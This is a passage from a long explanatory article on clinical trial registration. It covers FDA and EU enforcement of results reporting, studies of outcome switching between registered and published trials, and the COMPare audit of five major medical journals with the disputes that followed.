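The FDA first sends the sponsor a private warning letter, called a Pre-Notice, which allows 30 days to correct the record, according to FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*. If the agency then decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it issues a public Notice of Noncompliance, which allows another 30 days. After that it can seek a fine. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) gives the maximum as $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day. A sponsor that ignored a Notice for a year after the deadline could owe about $3.7 million, which would hurt a small biotech company much more than a large drug maker. The government can also go to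 court, and the NIH can withhold grants.

In practice, the FDA has hardly gone beyond sending letters. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight Notices, all since 2021. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists the eight Notices and no fines. The recipients are mostly small firms, along with two individual doctors and a foundation, and none is a large drug company.

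The procedure is also slow. The FDA sent Acceleron Pharma, a biotech company, a Pre-Notice about a kidney cancer trial on 20 July 2020 but did not send the Notice, its first ever, until 27 April 2021. In the seven cases for which the agency has published both dates, the gap ranged from about nine months to just over two years. The Notices do seem to work. UAEM, a campaign group for wider access to medicines, criticised the FDA for never imposing a fine but called the Notices "highly successful" in getting sponsors to comply. The FDA lists response letters in six of the eight cases.

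Most sponsors that miss the deadline never get a letter. In April 2026 FDA published an internal analysis of trials that were past the deadline and very likely to come under the Act, and 29.6% of them had no results on the register. Other estimates differ because they count different things. The *Undark* article cites an analysis in which 59% of trials missed the deadline, including those that posted results late. The article puts the share still missing at about 20%, based on a tracker run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute. The institute runs it because the FDA does not track compliance in public, according to the tracker's page, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* By the tracker's estimate, the government could have collected more than $120 billion in fines.

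Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". A missing entry does not show why results went unreported. Till Bruckner, a researcher at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden who campaigns for trial reporting, told *Undark* that publicly traded companies have an incentive to hide bad results. But he also said results can go unreported because a company drops a drug for commercial reasons, an academic changes laboratories before writing up the study, or a trial recruits too few patients to seem worth reporting.

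On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, more than nine times the number of Pre-Notices it had issued in the previous 13 years. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and imposed no penalty. The FDA told *Undark* that automated email let it reach more sponsors with its existing staff than reviewing each case would. Nicholas DeVito, who maintains the Oxford tracker, welcomed the messages but worried that they would be a one-off.

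The FDA has continued to take formal action on a small scale, sending noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Even if the Act were well enforced, its penalties would apply only to missing, false or misleading entries in the register. A sponsor could post every registered outcome there on time and then promote a different one in a journal article without breaking the Act.

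### The European Union's register

In the European Union, a sponsor that wants to test a medicine has to apply through the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), which also serves as the public register, so a trial cannot lawfully start without an entry. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation has governed all active trials since 31 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Clinical Trials Regulation In Ireland And The EU*. Sponsors must post results within a year of the end of the trial, with a summary for lay readers. Each member state sets its own penalties.

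European sponsors have been no more punctual in posting results. A study that Bruckner co-wrote, not yet peer-reviewed at the time, found that they had posted results on time for 49.6% of the trials that were due, and complete results for only 42%. The figures are from Pharmvestnik's *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*, a Russian trade-press account of reporting by the American outlet STAT News. Well after the 12-month deadline, some sponsors had uploaded blank or technical documents, or a note that they were still processing the data. Those trials would appear compliant in a register that counts any uploaded file as a result.

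Reminders have helped in Europe too. The Mondaq briefing reports a substantial increase in posted results after regulators wrote to late sponsors in 2025. In June 2026 a coalition of 20 health groups asked the European Medicines Agency to do more, and in July the agency announced automatic warnings before deadlines, a system for tracking overdue trials and public statistics on reporting. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that by November the agency had begun to keep these promises. He had earlier pointed out that it had not agreed to mark late trials in the register itself, where patients and doctors would see them, or to check the quality of what sponsors upload.

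## What comparisons of registered and published trials have found

Researchers have studied the effect of registration in two ways. Some have counted how often trials succeed now that investigators must name the primary outcome in advance. Many more have compared published articles with the trials' register entries to see whether the primary outcome is the same.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

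*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. It included 55 trials in adults that cost more than $500,000 a year and had a cardiovascular risk factor, a cardiovascular event or death as the primary outcome. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. One trial in each group found significant harm, and the rest found no clear effect. If the true success rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 2,000 times.

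Kaplan and Irvin recalculated every result by the same method, so the drop does not come from a change in how investigators described their findings. They chose large trials because investigators publish nearly all of them, so few failures could have gone unpublished.

All of the later investigators registered their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing their results, and none of the earlier ones did. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that this contributed to the drop in the success rate. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present those measures as the main result, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate. It is unknown whether the earlier investigators switched outcomes, but 7 of the 30 earlier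 articles did not name a primary outcome.

The dates are a problem for this explanation. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry existed before the results came out, even if patients had enrolled long before. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of their investigators had probably chosen their primary outcomes before they could register them, so registration could have discouraged only a late change in those trials. And since every trial published after 2000 was registered and none published before 2000 was, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that time.

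Kaplan and Irvin also considered other possible causes. A similar share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% of the earlier ones and 64% of the later ones), so the later trials had not shifted to the harder test of comparing new drugs with effective older ones. Drug companies remained interested, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some company funding or donated drugs.

Better standard care is harder to rule out as an explanation. Patients in both groups of a heart trial now get better background treatment than patients did in the 1970s, so a new drug has less left to prevent. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain the trend.

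The investigators also changed what they measured. Going by the primary outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than the number of deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did so. But the share of trials showing a benefit fell just as steeply among those that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

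*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that only 33, just over a quarter, favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. By comparison, the early heart trials succeeded unusually often and the later ones unusually rarely.

The institute's role also changed. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. A funder that helps design a trial knows what the protocol says and can object if the main outcome changes. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop, and the institute's oversight is at least as plausible an explanation.

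### Antidepressant trials whose plans the FDA already held

Antidepressants allow a cleaner comparison. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the FDA its protocols before the trials start, and must later report the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. The FDA therefore knows what each trial was meant to measure, even if the company tells a journal something different. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares journal articles with the FDA's reviews, as a 2008 study by Turner had done for older drugs.

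The 2008 study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged about half of them positive, and companies had published nearly all of those. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. Of the 37 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, only 4 (11%) were published with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's. The rest were either unpublished or published as if they were positive.

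This made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues expressed each drug's advantage over placebo as a fraction of the normal spread in patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so a doctor who read only the journals would have overestimated the benefit by about a third. Using the FDA's data instead of the published data lowered the estimated benefit by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone.

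In their 2022 study, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of them positive, and companies had published all 15 of those accurately. Of the other 15, companies had published 7 accurately (47%) and 6 not at all. The average advantage over placebo was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap half as large as the earlier one. When they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared.

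The last two trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, show how a company can analyze the same outcome differently. The FDA judged that neither trial found a significant benefit. A single article reported both trials, using a different method to account for patients who had dropped out, and opened its results with a significant combined benefit. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the two trials using the FDA's figures would have given a p-value of 0.27. The separate results, neither of them significant, began on the fifth page of the results section.

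Unlike the heart trials, the antidepressant trials succeeded about as often in the later period as in the earlier one, in the FDA's judgement. That is what one would expect if sponsors had always had to keep to their plans when reporting to the FDA. Their reporting to journals did improve. In the earlier period, the plans in the FDA's files had protected the agency but had not stopped companies from giving doctors a different account.

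Turner and colleagues think that registration and the 2007 Act probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have been enough on their own. Their list of trials gives some support to the idea that registration helped. Of the 30 newer trials, all 22 listed with a register number reached a journal in some form, while 6 of the 8 without one went unpublished. Among the trials that the FDA did not judge positive, companies accurately published 6 of the 8 with a register number and 1 of the 7 without. This is weak evidence, though, because 5 of the 6 unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits or the age of its trials could account for most of the pattern.

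### How researchers compare a register entry with an article

Few drugs have FDA reviews that can be matched to articles in this way, so most researchers work from the public registers. They take a sample of published trials, look up each registration number and compare the primary outcome in the entry with the one in the article. The better studies use the last version of the entry dated before the trial began, which they can recover from the register's version history. Two people usually make the comparison separately and then settle any disagreements.

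Researchers who compare registered and published trials record a discrepancy if the article's primary outcome differs from the registered one, even if only in when it is measured. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* gives the hypothetical case of a diabetes drug whose investigators register blood sugar control at one month as the primary outcome but report it at two months.

Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies that compared articles with register entries. Eighteen of them used the entry current at the time, without checking its version history, and their median discrepancy rate was 26%. In the six studies with figures for outcomes registered before enrolment, the median was 41%. Jones and colleagues concluded that sponsors often edit their entries to match the article, which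 hides the discrepancy from a check against the current version. They consider 41% the more informative estimate.

### How often the primary outcome changed

Mathieu and colleagues published an early and influential comparison in 2009, which Jones and colleagues later included in their review. They examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals in 2008, three years after the editors' rule. Investigators had not registered 89 of these trials. They had registered 48 only after the trial ended, including 3 without a clear primary outcome. Another 39 had entries with no clear primary outcome. The other 147 were adequately registered, and in 46 of them (31%) the published primary outcome differed from the registered one.

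The median across all 27 studies in the review by Jones and colleagues was also 31%. Individual studies ranged from 0% to 100%, although the 100% came from a study with one usable trial. Jones and colleagues rated only five of the 27 studies at low risk of bias.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, drew a random sample from all fields of medicine, without limiting it to particular journals. They searched for articles published between 2011 and 2015 that mentioned a register, and examined 559 trials. Investigators had registered 92 trials after they ended, 74 trials had no clear primary outcome in the register, and 4 had no entry. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33%) had at least one change to the primary outcome. The most common change, in 66 trials, was to leave out a registered primary outcome or stop calling it primary. In 40 trials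 investigators introduced a new primary outcome, in 17 they changed the date of measurement, in 6 they demoted the registered outcome to secondary, and in 1 they promoted a registered secondary outcome to primary.

Discrepancy rates vary by field. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, studied cancer drug trials that measured something other than survival, such as the time before a tumour grew. They found switching in 39 of 216 (18%). Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found it in 23 of 101 (23%). The investigators did not mention the change in any of the 23. Of the 466 articles examined in *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, 124 (27%) reported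 primary outcomes that did not match the registered ones at all, and only four articles gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

Outcome switching was much more common in trials of Covid-19 drugs. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, compared registered and published outcomes in 212 trials and found a switch in 104 (49%), using a broad definition that included a change of metric or time frame. Investigators studying a new disease had good reasons to change their plans as they learned more, as the remdesivir team did. But only 16 of the 104 articles disclosed a change, even though Kapp and colleagues counted any mention of one as disclosure.

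Some researchers also register observational studies, although the editors' rule does not require it. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* (*BMJ*, 2026) examined 124 such studies registered within a month of starting. The primary outcome had changed in 60 (48%), and the researchers explained the change in 2 of those. Although they had registered voluntarily, these researchers followed their plans no more closely than trial investigators.

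Late registration is also common, and its extent varies just as widely. In six studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 15% of trials were registered before enrolment. Kapp and colleagues found that 140 of 251 Covid-19 trials (56%) were registered before enrolment, and Pellat and colleagues found that 49 of their 101 trials were registered after the start date. When a trial is registered late, even a perfect match between its registry entry and the article is weak evidence that its outcomes were not switched.

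Company-funded trials do not switch outcomes more often than others. Eight of the nine studies in the review by Jones and colleagues that examined funding found no significant relationship, and the ninth found fewer discrepancies in company-funded trials. Among the trials for which Chen and colleagues could calculate an effect, the primary outcome had changed in 26 of 132 with commercial funding (20%) and 49 of 132 with public funding (37%). Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado offer two explanations for a similar result. Companies often hire professional research firms, which may plan a trial more carefully before registering it. Companies may also leave their unsuccessful trials unpublished, leaving no article to compare with the register.

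### Whether the changes favoured significant results

A change looks more suspicious if it makes the trial look more successful. Researchers usually say that a change favours significance if the investigators introduced a significant primary outcome, or dropped or demoted one that was not significant. They can judge this only when the article reports results for those outcomes. The table gives four counts of changes that favoured significance. The second comes from a study, cited by Prieto and colleagues, of trials in high-impact journals.

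| Source | Changes that could be judged | Changes that favoured significance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| High-impact journals, cited by Prieto and colleagues | 82 | 54 (66%) |
| Pellat and colleagues | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* | 57 | 44 (77%) |

Three of the four counts suggest deliberate choice, but 50% is the wrong benchmark for them. If an investigator demotes a primary outcome before seeing any data, and that outcome is later not significant, the change counts as favouring significance. Many trials fail on their primary outcome, so many innocent demotions would be counted this way. The counts would be more informative if researchers knew how often unchanged outcomes were significant.

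Mathieu and colleagues could judge only 23 of the 46 discrepancies they found, because the articles on the other 23 lacked the necessary results. An investigator who wants to hide a failed outcome has a reason to leave out its result, so the unjudged changes may include the worst.

Chen and colleagues compared the size of treatment effects in trials whose primary outcome had changed and trials whose primary outcome had not. They converted each result to an odds ratio and inverted it where necessary, so that a figure below 1 always favoured the treatment. The odds ratios were on average 16% lower in the trials with changed outcomes. If the unchanged trials had an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, the changed ones would have about 0.67. The gap remained after they adjusted for differences in funding, design and quality.

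However, this result depends heavily on trials with more than two groups. When Chen and colleagues left those trials out, the gap shrank to 4%, which could easily be chance. There were only 74 of them, but they supplied 207 of the 487 comparisons. A few unusual trials may have produced most of the result, or switching may help investigators most when they have several groups to choose from, as Simmons and colleagues' simulations would suggest. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

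Direct evidence of intent is rare. For *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), researchers obtained the protocols of 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes out of their articles. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the protocols and articles clearly showed that they had. Some may have forgotten or misunderstood the question, but their answers suggest that asking investigators is less reliable than reading the protocol.

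### Vague entries

Many register entries are too vague to compare with the published paper. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, 4% to 48% of entries had an undefined or unclear primary outcome (median 15%). Only 30 of the 124 cohort studies in the *BMJ* (24%) met a stricter standard, which required four of the five details that Prieto and colleagues call for.

If a registry entry lists the outcome only as "pain" and the article reports the average change on a ten-point scale at week 12, the public record would look the same in three different cases. The investigators may have planned that exact measure from the start and filled in the form carelessly, put off the decision until the data came in, or tried three scales at four dates and reported the best result.

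Researchers have handled unclear registry entries in different ways, which partly explains why their rates of switching differ. Pellat and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "imprecise outcome registration", and did not count them as switching. Mathieu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues excluded trials with unclear entries from the start. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado counted rewording as a minor switch, and about half of the 39 switches they found were minor.

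Published rates of switching cover only trials with usable registry entries, because vague entries are excluded. An investigator who changes an outcome registered as a named scale at a named week can be caught, but the rates don't include investigators who kept their choices open by registering only "pain".

A more useful figure for readers is the share of trials whose published outcome can be confirmed. In 101 of the 323 trials (31%) sampled by Mathieu and colleagues, the article matched a clear register entry made before the trial ended. The same was true of 259 of the 559 trials (46%) sampled by Chen and colleagues. The second figure is higher partly because Chen and colleagues searched for articles that mentioned a register, so almost all their trials had an entry.

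### Why switching after 2005 does not show that registration failed

These rates measure how often investigators depart from a registered plan, but they are not enough to judge whether registration works. That would require knowing how often investigators would have departed from their plans without it, which is hard to find out because unregistered trials usually have no public plan to compare with the article.

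The Danish study gives a rough idea of how often outcomes changed before the editors' rule, since its researchers had the confidential protocols of trials approved a decade earlier. At least one primary outcome had been added, dropped or altered in 62% of them, about twice the rate that Mathieu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found in registered trials. Part of the difference may arise because a protocol describes an outcome in more detail than a register entry, which gives researchers more ways to find a mismatch. Jones and colleagues cite a 2011 review that found discrepancies in 33% to 67% of trials when researchers used protocols, and in 18% to 31% when they used registers. That gap would account for most of the apparent improvement.

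Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found switching in 14% of the cancer trials that investigators had registered before recruiting patients and 24% of those they had registered later. The difference is in the expected direction but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and investigators who register on time may also be more careful in general. This difference and the rise from 11% to 47% in accurate reporting of unsuccessful antidepressant trials make a modest benefit from registration plausible, but neither proves it.

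Registration also made the remaining switches easier to detect. In the 1990s, a doctor who suspected that a trial's main outcome had changed could do little without the sponsor's files, as the long dispute over Study 329 showed. Today a doctor can often find out in a few minutes if the investigators registered early and wrote a clear entry.

Editors and peer reviewers could make the same check before publication, but they seldom seem to. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers do not routinely consult the register and that very few journals make it a priority. Turner and colleagues complain that many journals that claim to follow the editors' rule still publish trials registered late or not at all. Kapp and colleagues tested peer review directly by comparing the preprints of 78 Covid-19 trials with the versions later published in journals. They found no major improvement in most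 of the items they checked.

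## The COMPare audit of five medical journals

In October 2015, researchers at the University of Oxford began comparing every new trial in five leading medical journals with its original plan, a check that editors and peer reviewers seldom make. They wrote to the journal whenever the two differed. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and author, led the project, called COMPare (short for the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine Outcome Monitoring Project). Earlier researchers had measured how often investigators switch outcomes, and Goldacre's group also wanted to know whether journals would correct the individual articles.

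### How the audit worked

The five journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were on the public list of journals that endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines. Under item 6a of the 2010 version, authors should define every primary and secondary outcome completely, and under item 6b they should report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons".

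COMPare used the same standard. If the authors declared a change, the auditors counted the outcome as correctly reported without judging the reason. A commenter on the project's website thought this was too lenient, since authors could drop a planned analysis for a weak reason and still get full marks.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues first looked for each trial's original outcomes in a protocol dated before the trial began, or in a later one with a log of changes that revealed them. If they found neither, they used the last version of the register entry from before the start date. If there was no such entry, they treated every outcome in the article as new.

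One researcher, usually a medical student, listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for each one. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic then repeated the work in full. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours.

The group sent a letter about every trial with an undeclared discrepancy. The letters followed a template and stated only what differed from the plan and what CONSORT required, without mentioning the authors' possible motives. The group had to send them quickly because *The Lancet* accepted letters for only two weeks after publication and NEJM for three. The group also posted its coding of every outcome online so that authors and editors could challenge it.

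### What the auditors found

COMPare covered all 67 trials that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. Investigators correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of the 818 secondary outcomes (55%) that they had specified in advance. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The 23 misreported primary outcomes, 368 misreported secondary outcomes and 365 undeclared additions total 756 discrepancies.

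| Journal | Trials | Pre-trial protocol public | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
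| NEJM | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 29 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The group had to write letters on 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but that figure overstates the problem for primary outcomes. The average trial had about 12 secondary outcomes, and omitting just one without explanation was enough to prompt a letter. In 13 trials (19%), the authors had left out or demoted a primary outcome. That is below the median of 31% in the review by Jones and colleagues, which also counted new primary outcomes and changes in timing.

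The figures for individual journals are less reliable, especially for the *BMJ*, which published only three trials in those six weeks. Goldacre and colleagues also did not test whether the discrepancies made treatments look better, so the audit cannot show how often a switch misled readers about a drug.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%). The *BMJ* put both of its letters online straight away. *Annals* put all five online and later printed two. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20 letters after an average of 150 days, and one took 257 days. *NEJM* and *JAMA* published none.

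### One disputed trial, outcome by outcome

The REEACT trial tested two computer programs that teach cognitive behavioural therapy to people with depression. Patients who used the programs on top of usual care from their family doctor did no better than those who had usual care alone. The trialists reported this in the *BMJ* in November 2015, and COMPare wrote on 17 December to say that the reported outcomes differed from those in the register. The journal posts letters beneath the article, so readers can find the whole exchange under Gilbody and colleagues (2015), *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*.

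The register entry from before the trial listed the primary outcome as depression at four months, measured with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about symptoms, and an "ICD-10 depression score", apparently based on the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The secondary outcomes included quality of life, measured with the EQ-5D at 4, 12 and 24 months.

The trialists did not mention the ICD-10 score in the article. They first replied that they had registered the PHQ-9 and that nothing was inconsistent. COMPare pointed out that the register also named a second measure, and that a Google search for the phrase used there found only the trial's own entry.

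On 12 January 2016 the *BMJ* printed a correction under the article's title. According to the correction, the original protocol paired the PHQ-9 with a computerised diagnostic interview, but the trialists reduced the primary outcome to the PHQ-9 alone before the trial began and did not collect the interview data. On this account, they left an abandoned outcome in the register and did not explain it in the article, but they did not hide a result.

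The register described the PHQ-9 questionnaire as a measure of depression severity, but the trialists reported the share of patients who scored above a cut-off of 10. In Drysdale (2016), *REEACT in the BMJ*, the COMPare team objected that the trialists had not registered this cut-off in advance. The trialists replied that their protocol defined the outcome as "depressed/not depressed", but the version they cited was from December 2012, three years after they had begun collecting data. The *BMJ*'s correction did not mention the cut-off, so the public exchange does not show when the trialists chose it.

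The same cut-off accounted for three of the secondary outcomes in the article, one for each date, which COMPare counted as new and undeclared.

The trialists had left out the EQ-5D results because they planned to publish them in a separate economic paper, which they called a common practice. They also noted that the article referred readers to a full economic evaluation elsewhere. COMPare answered that nobody reading the article would know that the evaluation contained three of the registered outcomes. Both points are fair, and the trialists agreed that they could have been more specific. COMPare's letter had counted the EQ-5D as one missing outcome, but Drysdale's later post counted it as three, one for each date, so the size of a discrepancy depends partly on how the auditors count.

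The *BMJ*'s editors acknowledged that they should have caught the problem in review, but said they were convinced of the trial's integrity. Two days after the correction, the trialists accepted that "by rule" they had not been fully transparent. They still thought it unfair that COMPare had scored the trial at 60% on its website, because their full report to the funder had a chapter on changes to the protocol. They had not published that report when the *BMJ* article appeared. The trial found no benefit, so these discrepancies can hardly have been an attempt to make a failed treatment look successful.

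### What the editors said in their defence

The editors of *Annals* replied that a trial's plan can be wrong and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They argued that investigators may need to change the plan because too few patients have heart attacks, for example, or because an ethics board or peer reviewer asks them to. They added that sticking to the plan can keep a poor outcome measure in place, such as a blood test result when data on patients' health are available. In *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, Goldacre (2016) answered their letter line by line.

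COMPare agreed with nearly all of this. It objected that the authors had made changes without telling readers, and the editors' examples do not explain why an author would need to leave a change unreported. The editors said in the same letter that they asked authors to describe major differences from the plan, but in the five *Annals* trials, authors had labelled only 6% of the new outcomes as new.

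The editors had a stronger argument about registers. They said registers often contain "outdated, vague or erroneous entries", so they relied mainly on the protocol. *JAMA*'s editors took the same view, according to the letters in Goldacre (2016), *JAMA reject correction letters on all trials they have misreported*. They said inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who run the registers.

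The REEACT entry shows that the editors were right about quality, but a protocol is a better source only if it dates from before the trial and readers can see it. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. *JAMA* had published protocols with its articles since 2014, but COMPare found pre-trial versions for only 7 of 13 trials. In one case, investigators had changed the analysis of the secondary outcomes two years into the trial, and the only reason recorded in the log was "Incorporating Dr Israel's comments".

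A vague registry entry can make it hard to tell whether investigators switched outcomes. One example is an *Annals* trial that tested whether moderate drinking helps people with type 2 diabetes. Its investigators had registered "glycaemic control", meaning control of blood sugar, as a primary outcome. COMPare took this to mean HbA1c, a standard blood test of average sugar levels over recent months. The investigators reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome, and it did not change significantly. The primary outcomes they reported included fasting blood sugar and an index of insulin resistance, which both changed significantly. The *Annals* editors said that the investigators had defined the term differently. That may be true, but the wording of the entry fits either account, and COMPare could not find the protocol online.

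In letters published in Goldacre (2016), *How did NEJM respond when we tried to correct 20 misreported trials?*, NEJM's editors said that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although the journal was on CONSORT's list of endorsers. They preferred to rely on the judgement of their reviewers and editors. They also argued that COMPare's letters added nothing, because any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the register.

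This was truer of NEJM than of the other journals, since 19 of its 22 trials had a public pre-trial protocol. But few doctors will spend up to seven hours on such a check, and it is easy to get wrong, as NEJM's own editors showed. They gave journalists a list of six errors they said COMPare had made about a trial of a drug combination for hepatitis C. COMPare replied to five of the six in *Errors in New England Journal of Medicine responses on trial 22*. One planned outcome was whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The editors said the article reported this, but the figure they pointed to came from the fourth week of treatment. They also defended an outcome that COMPare had already marked as correctly reported.

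In the same trial, the investigators clearly switched a primary outcome. They had registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as a primary outcome, but reported it as a secondary one. NEJM's editors replied that the figure was in the article, which COMPare had never disputed. Henry Drysdale of COMPare told Retraction Watch, in *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed*, that the switch changed the meaning of the results because readers give secondary outcomes much less weight.

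Editors at both *NEJM* and *JAMA* said that they lacked the space to print every secondary outcome. *NEJM*'s trials did average 18 secondary outcomes each. Joel Singer, a trialist who commented on Drysdale's post, added that investigators are often under pressure to publish the main result quickly, and that journals are less interested in a later paper on the rest. However, COMPare accepted results in online appendices, and authors who left out planned outcomes had also added several new ones.

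*JAMA*'s editors also complained that the letters were repetitive and gave numbers without naming the outcomes. COMPare replied that the journal's 400-word limit left no room for a full list, and rewrote its later letters to name every misreported outcome. *JAMA* published none of those either. Its editors had said they would consider letters about major discrepancies with the final protocol, such as a demoted primary outcome, but not ordinarily letters about missing secondary outcomes or mismatches with the register. Yet *JAMA* was among the journals that promised in 2005 to review register entries when considering a trial.

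### How the trialists replied

Twenty trial teams replied to the 23 published letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) sorted the replies by theme in a companion paper, *COMPare*, and concluded that nearly all contained an inaccurate or problematic statement. Because they were judging replies to their own criticism, the quotations are more useful than the totals.

The most serious disagreement was about when a plan has to be final. The PATHWAY-2 investigators, who tested drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, said they had published a detailed analysis plan before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. COMPare answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial starts.

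The trialists had a point if they settled their outcomes before unmasking, but readers could not easily check that. The PATHWAY-2 team had left a confusing record, with different sets of outcomes in a protocol and two registers.

Another team said COMPare's counting exaggerated the amount of switching. They had measured depression and anxiety at the start of the trial and on six later dates, and COMPare counted 21 undeclared outcomes because they had specified none of the dates in advance. This does inflate the totals, since all 21 came from one omission in the register. But CONSORT treats each date as a separate outcome, because each gives researchers another chance at a good result.

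Other replies were weaker. One team said word limits had kept them from fully describing two of their three primary outcomes, although their paper also reported 16 undeclared new outcomes. Several authors stressed how hard trials are to run, or said they had no reason to manipulate the findings. Another team wrote that COMPare's approach placed it "outside the research community".

Of the 58 teams that COMPare had written about, eight publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and six of those added caveats or further questionable claims. Many of the others never had to respond, because their journal had rejected COMPare's letter. Three teams apologised for not updating the register to match what they reported, but that update would only have made the discrepancy harder to see.

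Goldacre and colleagues do not claim to know why authors gave these answers. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and others may have been protecting their reputations. Authors may also have had little reason to learn the rules, since they could expect the argument to end after one exchange of letters. The journals did little to discourage that expectation. *The Lancet* printed two of COMPare's replies to the trialists, and the *BMJ* and *Annals* printed none, although both accepted comments online.

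### COMPare's own record

COMPare published a plan for its own study, so it too had to report its planned outcomes and declare any changes. Its primary outcomes were the share of planned outcomes that trial authors reported, the share of reported outcomes that were new and undeclared, the share of letters that journals published, and the delay before publication. At the end, the group added the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome and the number with a pre-trial protocol online. Goldacre and colleagues declared both additions. They wanted the first for comparison with the review by Jones and colleagues, and added the second because some editors had claimed that protocols were more reliable than registers.

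Authors and editors checked the public coding sheets for errors, and Goldacre and colleagues accepted that two of the 756 discrepancies (0.26%) had been recorded in error. In both cases the auditors had marked an outcome as missing when the authors had reported it in different words, in one case only in the discussion section. There may be more errors, because most of the 58 teams did not reply publicly.

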